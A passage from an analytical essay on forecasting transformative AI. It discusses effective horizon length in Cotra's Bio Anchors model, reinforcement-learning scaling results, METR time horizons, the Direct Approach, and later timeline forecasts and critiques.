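In an online exchange about Cotra's model, Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed about what the horizon length describes. Kokotajlo said he was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon, and thought people might have a short one too, perhaps about a second, because the brain updates constantly. Shah replied that this was a "type error", since horizon length is a property of a task and not of the method used to learn it. GPT-3 can do many tasks, each spanning at most the 2,048 tokens the model takes in at once. Its 300 billion training tokens amount to more than 100 million examples of that length. Shah therefore thought GPT-3's ability to do some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens was consistent with Cotra's framework.

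Kokotajlo pointed to Cotra's definition, which concerns the amount of data per sample in training. Shah agreed that the definition fitted Kokotajlo's reading. He thought the ambiguity arose because Cotra's report considers a model trained for a single task, so the task and the training have the same horizon. But he wanted a forecast to give different dates for AI that summarises text as well as a person and AI that works as well as a personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretraining. Only the horizon length in Cotra's formula could produce that difference.

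Shah and Kokotajlo agreed that pretraining on short data could keep the average horizon short. When each put all the weight on short horizons, Shah's version of the model gave a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo's gave 2031. Their other changes to the model therefore mattered about as much as the horizon.

The compute formula requires Kokotajlo's reading, because total compute depends on the average length of the data points a developer uses. Shah's reading is easier to apply in advance, since a forecaster can look at a task and judge how long feedback will take.

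### An experiment that varied only the horizon

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran the kind of study Cotra had called for, a controlled experiment at OpenAI that varied the horizon. At each step, a network classified a handwritten digit and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The digits came in random order, so an answer had no effect on later rewards.

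The researchers then made the learning algorithm credit each answer with the rewards from later steps as well, as though the answer might have affected them. They varied the horizon h, which measures how far ahead the algorithm counted rewards, from 1 to 256 steps. At h = 1, each answer got credit only for its own reward. At longer horizons, rewards for unrelated answers added noise, and the network had to train on more digits to average it out.

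They worked out the expected size of this effect for a simple learning algorithm. The noise in each update of the parameters is approximately

S + Q × (h + 1/h − 2)

where S is the noise inherent in the task and Q measures the noise from crediting the wrong answers. At h = 1 the second term is zero. Averaging over twice as many examples cancels a doubling of the noise, so the number of steps needed to reach a given score should be close to

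steps = a + b × h

where a and b depend on the network and the score. The researchers counted the steps that networks of many sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed this straight line closely, though less so for short horizons and larger networks. At the very shortest horizons, the number of steps even fell as h rose, probably because of poorly chosen training settings.

Cotra's formula has no equivalent of a, so a horizon 1,000 times longer always requires 1,000 times more compute. The straight line matches this only when b × h is much larger than a. If a and b × h are equal at a horizon of 1,000 steps, raising the horizon from 1 to 1,000 only doubles the training needed, while raising it from 1,000 to a million increases it 500-fold. Hilton and colleagues conclude that compute eventually grows in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra assumed, but they do not know whether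 the fixed part, a, is ever small enough to ignore in realistic tasks.

The experiment also left out much of what makes long tasks hard. The network got a reward at every step, and its answers did not change what it saw next. In a real long task, a model may have to try many approaches before it earns any reward. Cotra's effective horizon length is meant to include sparse rewards and noise, but Hilton and colleagues isolated only the delay.

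### Evidence from games

Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on three simple video games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Game scores need not improve smoothly, since it may take great skill to earn the first few points and little more to earn the rest. They therefore measured a network's performance by the least compute with which any network of the same family could reach its score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it roughly follows

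I^−s = (N_c/N)^u + (T_c/T)^w

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of steps of experience. The other symbols are fitted constants. This is almost the same form as the law of Kaplan and colleagues for text.

The best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. This implies that experience has to grow as model size to a power between about 0.25 and 1.5. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 lies within that range, but the range is so wide that a model 1,000 times larger could need anywhere from 6 to 30,000 times as much experience. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally. They leave open the possibility that careful measurement would show the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.5 for every task, as for Chinchilla.

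At a given model size, Dota needed about 2,000 times as much training as the digits with h = 1, although the exponents were very similar. Hilton and colleagues suspect that a longer horizon explains much of this difference. In the digit experiment, lengthening the horizon mainly multiplied the compute needed at every model size and probably left the exponent unchanged. That supports Cotra's choice to treat H as a separate factor. But all these networks learned from scratch, so the results cannot show how many long attempts a pretrained model would need.

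### Cotra's change of view in 2022

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Several of her reasons concerned horizon length.

In her report, Cotra imagined a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, and AI made their field progress ten times faster, they would be only one year away. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and perhaps a shorter horizon.

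She had argued for long horizons mainly because a model would need to learn new skills efficiently, and she had not seen much evidence since 2020 that developers could train such a model cheaply. GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but a bilingual person who sees two English sentences translated into French also understands the task almost at once. GPT-3's ability is therefore little evidence that a model could efficiently learn a skill that takes a person weeks. Hilton and colleagues later roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota play to match a network with 5 billion steps of experience, which makes people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. They expected the difference to be smaller for pretrained models.

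Cotra came to think that the first transformative models might not need this ability, because a coding model could speed up AI research while doing work close to what it had seen in training. Code is plentiful, and in her view most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it. Her argument implies that the transfer gap is smaller for AI research than for most other sciences, though nobody had measured it.

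Cotra also gave substantial weight to a new anchor called "GPT-N". A typical data point lasts about 32 subjective seconds in her short-horizon anchor, but about one second for a language model. Under the new anchor, training takes roughly the compute needed to scale up a language model to the size of a brain, or about a thirtieth of the short-horizon estimate. The anchor allows for reinforcement learning but assumes that it needs many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. This is an assumption about transfer, and she did not derive it from a transfer law.

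Her shift also had causes unrelated to the horizon. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and she now expected commercial success and AI assistance to speed up research. One objection to her lower bar is that experiments need compute as well as researchers. If compute is the bottleneck, replacing every researcher with a faster one would not make AI progress ten times faster.

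### How much a model learns from a long attempt

Since 2024, developers have trained language models extensively with reinforcement learning, which provides a test of the GPT-N assumption. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can gain from each kind of training. In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits, because that is about what it takes to pick out one token from the vocabulary. Once the model predicts text well, a token provides only about 3 bits. (Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is equivalent to 2.8 bits.)

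Thinking Machines estimated that reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and a model gets that much only if it succeeds half the time. Ord guesses that early reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens per attempt at hard mathematics problems, and that the longest software tasks models could do in 2025 took about a million. For the same compute, learning from million-token attempts therefore provides roughly a millionth of the information that pretraining does.

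Going from 10,000 to a million tokens per attempt cuts the information per token by a factor of 100. In Cotra's formula, a task 100 times longer likewise needs 100 times the training compute. Ord points out that these information figures are upper limits, and that developers may be able to raise them by rewarding partial success. The argument limits what a model can learn from each attempt, but doesn't establish how much a pretrained model still has to learn.

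DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed very little reinforcement learning. Its 5.3 million attempts could have provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or less than a megabyte. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute used for this training at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

On one of Cotra's views about transfer, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must have a long horizon. If 1% of a language model's data points were attempts of 10,000 tokens and the rest were single tokens, training would take about 100 times as much compute as pretraining alone. DeepSeek's model had already trained on trillions of tokens, so its attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of its data points. They raised the average length of a data point by at most about 4%. Later models used much more reinforcement learning. A chart xAI showed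 at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, but even that would only double the average length.

Some of these attempts fell within Cotra's medium range. At three or four words per subjective second, a model produces about five tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens take more than half an hour. For problems of this kind, the GPT-N assumption was much more accurate than an average horizon of minutes or hours would have been.

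The result may not carry over to other kinds of work. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces great depth in a narrow area but little breadth. DeepMind hoped that its early game-playing systems would apply what they learned from one Atari game to others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If the same is true of language models, long attempts at programming will do little to prepare a model for running a company, and each new field will need long attempts of its own.

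### Measured curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores improve with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share before training and A is the ceiling. At C_mid, the model has made half the possible gain. B sets the steepness and was about 2 for their best training recipe. With that value, going from a tenth to nine tenths of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the second half closely.

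When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling and eventually did better. Longer attempts therefore took more compute but allowed some gains that shorter ones did not. The problems stayed the same, so this tested the effect of longer thinking, not longer tasks.

A larger model with 17 billion active parameters beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller one used. This is consistent with the positive size exponent for Python, although the two models also differed in design. Khatri and colleagues left it to future work to find a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together. Such a law would be much closer to what Shah needed than the Python law is.

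It would also have to predict well over a long range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the existing runs almost perfectly. They predicted mathematics scores reliably at up to twice the compute, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably, and those tasks are more like the ones in the forecast.

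Reinforcement learning may give poor returns at larger scales. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind this estimate thin, because it consists of a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that Khatri and colleagues' training recipe improved more than twice as steeply as an older method, though with much less compute than OpenAI used.

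Longer attempts could explain part of the poor return. In a discussion of the paper, Ord calculated that if attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Hilton and colleagues had speculated that something similar happens as training goes on, because a model that has mastered skills with quick feedback moves on to those with slower feedback.

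### METR's time horizon is a different measure

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with introducing the idea of time horizons. The term now usually refers to METR's measure, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This measure is easy to confuse with effective horizon length.

| | Effective horizon length | METR's time horizon |
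|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The length of one training data point | What a finished model can do |
| Whose time it counts | The model's subjective time | A skilled person's working time |
| Use in a forecast | Multiplies the compute needed for training | Tracks progress towards long tasks |

The time a person needs for a task can differ a great deal from the task's effective horizon length in training. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's tasks. Ord guesses that it wrote around a million tokens per task on tasks of that length. In Cotra's terms, that is about 56 subjective hours, or 37 times as long as a person would take. If o3 had learned the task from rewards at the end of each attempt, each data point would have lasted 56 subjective hours, but if it had learned the necessary skills from predicting text, each would have lasted a fraction of a second.

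METR measured a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A steady rise from one hour to 27 would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two values come from different sets of tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR needed longer ones to keep measuring progress.

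### What the rise implies about transfer

No developer could have afforded to train only on data points as long as these tasks. GPT-4 trained on roughly 10^13 tokens. If each token had instead been a 27-hour attempt at human speed, training would have taken about 500,000 times as much compute, or 10^31 FLOP, and cost about $40 trillion at the 2020 price Finnveden used. Models must therefore have learned most of what they need for day-long tasks from much shorter data, or from relatively few long attempts.

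The speed of the rise is weaker evidence. If the compute used for the largest training runs grew 12-fold every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, then effective compute, which combines the two, would have grown about 25-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. That is close to the 27-fold rise in the time horizon, so these trends would be consistent with task length growing in proportion to effective compute. The evidence does rule out the much higher level of compute implied by training from scratch on long attempts.

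A model's time horizon can also grow without any new long-range skill. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, it can succeed half the time at a one-hour task with an hourly failure rate of 50%, but a 27-hour task requires a rate of about 2.5%. Making fewer mistakes in short steps, or catching them sooner, would be enough to reach the lower rate, so the model would need little training specific to the long task.

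*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's earlier 2026 results, treats the recent pace as less permanent. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

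### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's longest tasks may take a person a long time without having a long effective horizon. A programmer can run tests every few minutes to see whether the last change worked. A day of programming may therefore break down into short steps, as a game of Dota did for OpenAI's model. If so, the rise to 27 hours is evidence that models can complete many short steps in sequence, but weak evidence that they can learn from short data to do work whose results take months to appear.

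Tasks that can be checked automatically are also easier to train on directly. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so weaker performance on such tasks does not mean that progress has stopped.

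Cotra's 2022 argument depends heavily on how much of AI research can be checked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides some evidence from inside a company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. A doubling is well short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's example, but the models involved still had trouble designing a useful evaluation.

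## How later forecasts handle transfer, and how the 2020 estimate has fared

Few forecasters after Cotra have tried to estimate the effective horizon length. Researchers at Epoch AI asked instead how much text a model could write before an expert noticed that a model had written it. More recently, several forecasters have extrapolated METR's time horizon. Neither approach uses a transfer law, but both depend on how much models can learn from easily obtained data.

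### How long a model can pass for a scientist

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used a scaling law for training from scratch to set an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level work. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach because it starts from a model's loss instead of a comparison with the brain. It assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as the person. But a competent model's work doesn't have to look human. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style no person would use. A transformative model may therefore need less compute than the upper limit.

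The calculation uses the difference between a model's loss, L, and the irreducible loss, E. This difference, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real human text. It also equals the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote the text. As the difference shrinks, the judge has to read more. For a judge who wants to be 90% sure, the expected number of tokens is

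k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

where s is the slowdown, or how many times more text a human expert needs than the ideal judge. The 1.76 comes from odds of nine to one, which have a natural logarithm of 2.2, reduced to allow for cases in which the judge becomes confident of the wrong answer.

Chinchilla's loss is 0.156 above the irreducible level, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to identify its writing, and an expert with a slowdown of 50 would need about 560 tokens, or roughly a page.

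For transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a model that could pass for a person over much longer texts, such as a scientific paper. Estimates they collected from Epoch's staff put the slowdown between about 10 and 290 and the necessary length between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens (the 15th and 85th percentiles). The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens. With these values, L − E has to fall to about 0.0045, which requires at least 3 × 10^32 FLOP under the refitted formula. This is between Cotra's medians for short and medium horizons. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give about 10^35 FLOP.

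Length has a much larger effect here than in Cotra's formula, which requires only ten times the compute for a horizon ten times longer. Here, L − E must be ten times smaller for a text ten times longer, and that takes about 400,000 times as much compute. With the same slowdown, a model trained with 7 × 10^26 FLOP could pass for a scientist over 2,100 tokens, but doing so over 210,000 tokens would take about 10^38 FLOP.

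### From web text to scientific work

The Chinchilla law describes loss on general text, whereas the threshold concerns scientific writing. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method, reports that Epoch saw no reason why the law should not extend to scientific text. But the middle case requires about 2 × 10^16 training tokens, some 16,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, and scientific papers could supply only a tiny part of them. The forecast therefore assumes that there is no transfer gap, meaning that a model trained mostly on other text would predict papers as well as one trained on papers alone.

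Barnett's later experiment with Pythia shows how much a gap could matter. After fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens of mathematics papers, the estimated gap alone added 0.11 to the loss, about 25 times the total that the middle case allows. With a slowdown of 53, an expert could identify the model within about 850 tokens, no matter how long it had been pretrained. By the fitted exponent, shrinking the gap enough would take more than 10^26 tokens of papers. That figure is an extremely long extrapolation from a tiny sample. The confidence interval also includes a gap of zero, and larger models probably have smaller gaps. Still, if any gap persists, the method's result is no longer an upper limit.

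Writing about research is also different from doing it. The judge sees only the text, so a paper with invented but plausible measurements could pass. A stricter judge could try to repeat the work, but the Chinchilla formula does not describe that kind of test.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law applies only to the model and dataset it was derived from, and they call their estimate for transformative AI highly speculative. They propose measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90% sure who wrote it. Another proposal is to apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the result with the compute that developers actually needed. This would test the assumption that imitation gives an upper limit, but not the assumption about transfer.

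Epoch combined the compute estimate with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. According to Convergence Analysis, the resulting model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cautions that these outputs are not the researchers' overall views. Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, but this is little evidence against the model, which gave it only a 10% chance of doing so.

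People who accept some of the inputs to Epoch's Direct Approach model may still reject its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's projections of investment and algorithmic progress with projections from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the tournament's forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance.

### Replacing the transfer formula with a trend

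The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The forecasters have to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then simulates when developers will reach the required compute, allowing for limits on investment and chip production, and for faster research as AI takes over more of the work.

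A forecaster using this method does not need to know whether a model learned a skill from long attempts, short attempts or web text. The trend already reflects any transfer that has happened so far, along with better feedback, longer reasoning and everything else that Cotra's weights had to cover. The forecast is also easier to check, because METR publishes new measurements that can be compared with it before anyone trains a transformative model.

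But the trend doesn't show when transfer might stop helping. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the trend could continue for years even if AI improved more slowly at work that depends on scarce data. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from AI research ability to general ability very rough. Its model also assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. The model's median is late 2030, but Lifland set his own at mid-2032, partly because data might become a bottleneck and partly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

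Extrapolating the trend also requires an assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is nearly as wide as the one Cotra's choice of horizon produced. METR proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, which gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development.

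In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and adds other measures. The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months until the total reaches 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considers close to a lower bound, reaching 20 would take almost four years.

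A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the uncertain parameters and the methods share most of the model. None of the measures tests whether models can learn work whose results take months to appear.

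Later forecasts also use different milestones, which explains some of the spread between them. *AI Futures Model* cites a median of 2034 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, which still uses a compute requirement based on the brain. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median depended heavily on how the question described the milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland after both shortened their timelines by more than a year.

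| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| METR, February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research and development automated | Late 2032 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2033 |
| GATE | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Human-level AI, under two definitions | 2047 or 2116 |

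The medians are early, but the forecasts also give some probability to much later dates. In December 2025, Lifland's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder was 2085. In the later update, another member of the project put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 at 80%. From that update on, the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not count as evidence against them.

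### What growth did Cotra expect?

Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance of affordable compute for transformative AI by 2030, and several forecasters now consider dates around then about as likely as not. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most of her framework held up and that the main error was in the growth of effective compute. He says that she and Tom Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. (Davidson had extended her model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research.)

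The 3.6 seems to be a slip, since it is part of the measured growth, not the earlier forecast. In the same article, Alexander gets 10.7 by multiplying 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by a threefold gain from algorithms. The analysis he relies on, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives measured growth of about 12-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Cotra's own assumptions imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year after 2025, though she expected spending to rise faster before then.

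The correction increases the error but does not change its main cause. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%. They also left out the growing length of training runs. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Alexander argues that her main evidence, from an easy image recognition benchmark, understates progress at the frontier.

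Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters the measured growth. Crox's article shows that the 2030 date also depends on changing the amount of compute required.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

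For the second change, Crox assumed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take about six orders of magnitude more. These figures imply that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, instead of the 10^36 in the original model.

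Crox considers this change more debatable than the first, since nobody had measured the 2.5% directly. Like a trend-based forecast, it relies on what models can already do. If they can do part of the work, their performance already includes any gains from transfer, and the requirement no longer has to come from an assumed horizon length. The change lowers the requirement about 5,000-fold, compared with a 16-fold reduction in Shah's calculation.

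### How much algorithmic progress is really better data?

The threefold annual gain from algorithms is uncertain. An earlier estimate was that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from that period by removing them from small training runs, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

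Much of the remaining gain depends on scale. The advantage of transformers over earlier networks grows with the size of the training run, and so does the importance of the Chinchilla correction. If a developer adopts transformers once and then only increases compute, the advantage over earlier networks keeps growing, and a standard analysis counts that growth as algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hasn't changed. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, concludes that scale-dependent innovations account for most of the efficiency gains of the last decade. If that is right, slower growth in physical compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

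*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. This is close to the rate Cotra and Davidson assumed. The essay checks the estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 1/600 of the training cost. One plausible breakdown of the saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. These factors multiply to the right total, but they are guesses and were not measured separately.

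Better data is closely related to transfer. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a separate source of progress, though he presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. Developers now pay experts to write training examples and use large models to generate data for smaller ones. Both practices can bring the training data closer to the tasks that matter, which would appear in a transfer law as a smaller gap or more effective data transferred.

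A forecaster can therefore count the same gain twice. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. If that measured rate already includes gains from better pretraining data, subtracting them again would make the forecast too early. In Cotra's framework, lowering the compute requirement to account for transfer available in 2020 is separate from accounting for improvements in transfer since then.

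Estimates are much higher for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the method, and forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Developers catching up can train on the output of stronger models, which the first developer to reach a new level cannot do.

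Physical compute may also grow more slowly than it has. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that frontier training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year and forecasts a slowdown to about 3.5-fold. Part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, which developers are unlikely to keep extending.

### Was the method wrong as well?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply published the same month as Alexander's retrospective, argues that the compute requirement was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each is off by a factor of two, since five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five, but it fails if one of them has no real connection to the answer. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them is unsound. The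 essay's main example is the evolution anchor, in which tiny worms account for over 90% of the computation even though they have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

Alexander had already pointed out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. The reply is that the absurd extremes are a reason to distrust the middle as well. Crox's results partly support this, because faster growth alone brings Davidson's date only to late 2034. Getting to 2028 also takes a much lower requirement, based on observed performance.

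The critics also disagree about whether AI development has changed in a way that Cotra's method couldn't accommodate. In an earlier critique, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that new methods would make calculations like Cotra's obsolete. The reply argues that reasoning models, which use more compute while answering, are such a change. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024 but considers the change too small to explain much of the error.

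A commenter on the reply partly defended Cotra, arguing that reasoning gave developers about two years of progress almost free, but that using ever more compute per answer soon costs more than hiring people. At 10.7-fold growth a year, two years of progress equals about a hundredfold increase in effective compute. That is more than most estimates of the saving from transfer, but far less than the nine orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons.

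The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier criticised Cotra's model for a different reason. According to Alexander, Nostalgebraist saw it as an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, with computation getting cheaper until almost any requirement became affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's model usefully turned this one into a date. Recent growth in compute supports Alexander, because in Crox's figures spending accounts for a 2.5-fold annual increase and cheaper hardware for only a 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold increase. But Nostalgebraist had also noted how little evidence Cotra had for algorithmic progress, and Alexander concedes that this turned out to matter most.

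Two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research raised a related problem. The model used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve, so its range of dates was too narrow. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have given more weight to early dates, even if the central estimate had been wrong. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the report as a tool for informing a forecast, not a complete forecast. That fairly describes Cotra's intentions, but the report should still have shown how much its results depended on its least studied input.

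### What a saving in compute is worth in years

When effective compute grows faster, a given saving from transfer amounts to fewer years of growth. The number of years is the logarithm of the saving divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. The table uses Cotra's assumed rate after 2025, the measured growth in physical compute alone, and the measured growth in effective compute.

| Change in the compute required | Years at 2.2-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
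|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 16-fold (Shah's saving) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 300-fold (Finnveden's Chinchilla correction) | 7.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 10^7-fold (Shah's horizon multiplier) | 20.4 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 10^9-fold (Cotra's full range of horizons) | 26.3 | 16.2 | 8.7 |

At the fastest growth rate, an improvement in a transfer law that changes the compute requirement tenfold moves a forecast by only a year. Most forecasters' uncertainty about the growth rate alone makes a bigger difference than that. Whether transfer removes most of the horizon multiplier still matters, because it can move a forecast by seven years, and many medians are less than seven years away. Alexander's claim that the difference between horizons "doesn't register much" beside algorithmic progress is therefore too strong.

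The same growth rates give new dates for reaching Cotra's horizon medians. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP. Assuming algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that equals about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, or roughly 1/400 of the short-horizon median. The last column assumes that algorithms improve by only 30% a year, before and after 2025.

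| Horizon | Median compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's growth rates | 10.7-fold growth | 3.6-fold in compute, 1.3-fold in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 | 2036 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 | 2046 | 2031 | 2037 |
| Long | 10^38 | About 2060 | 2034 | 2042 |

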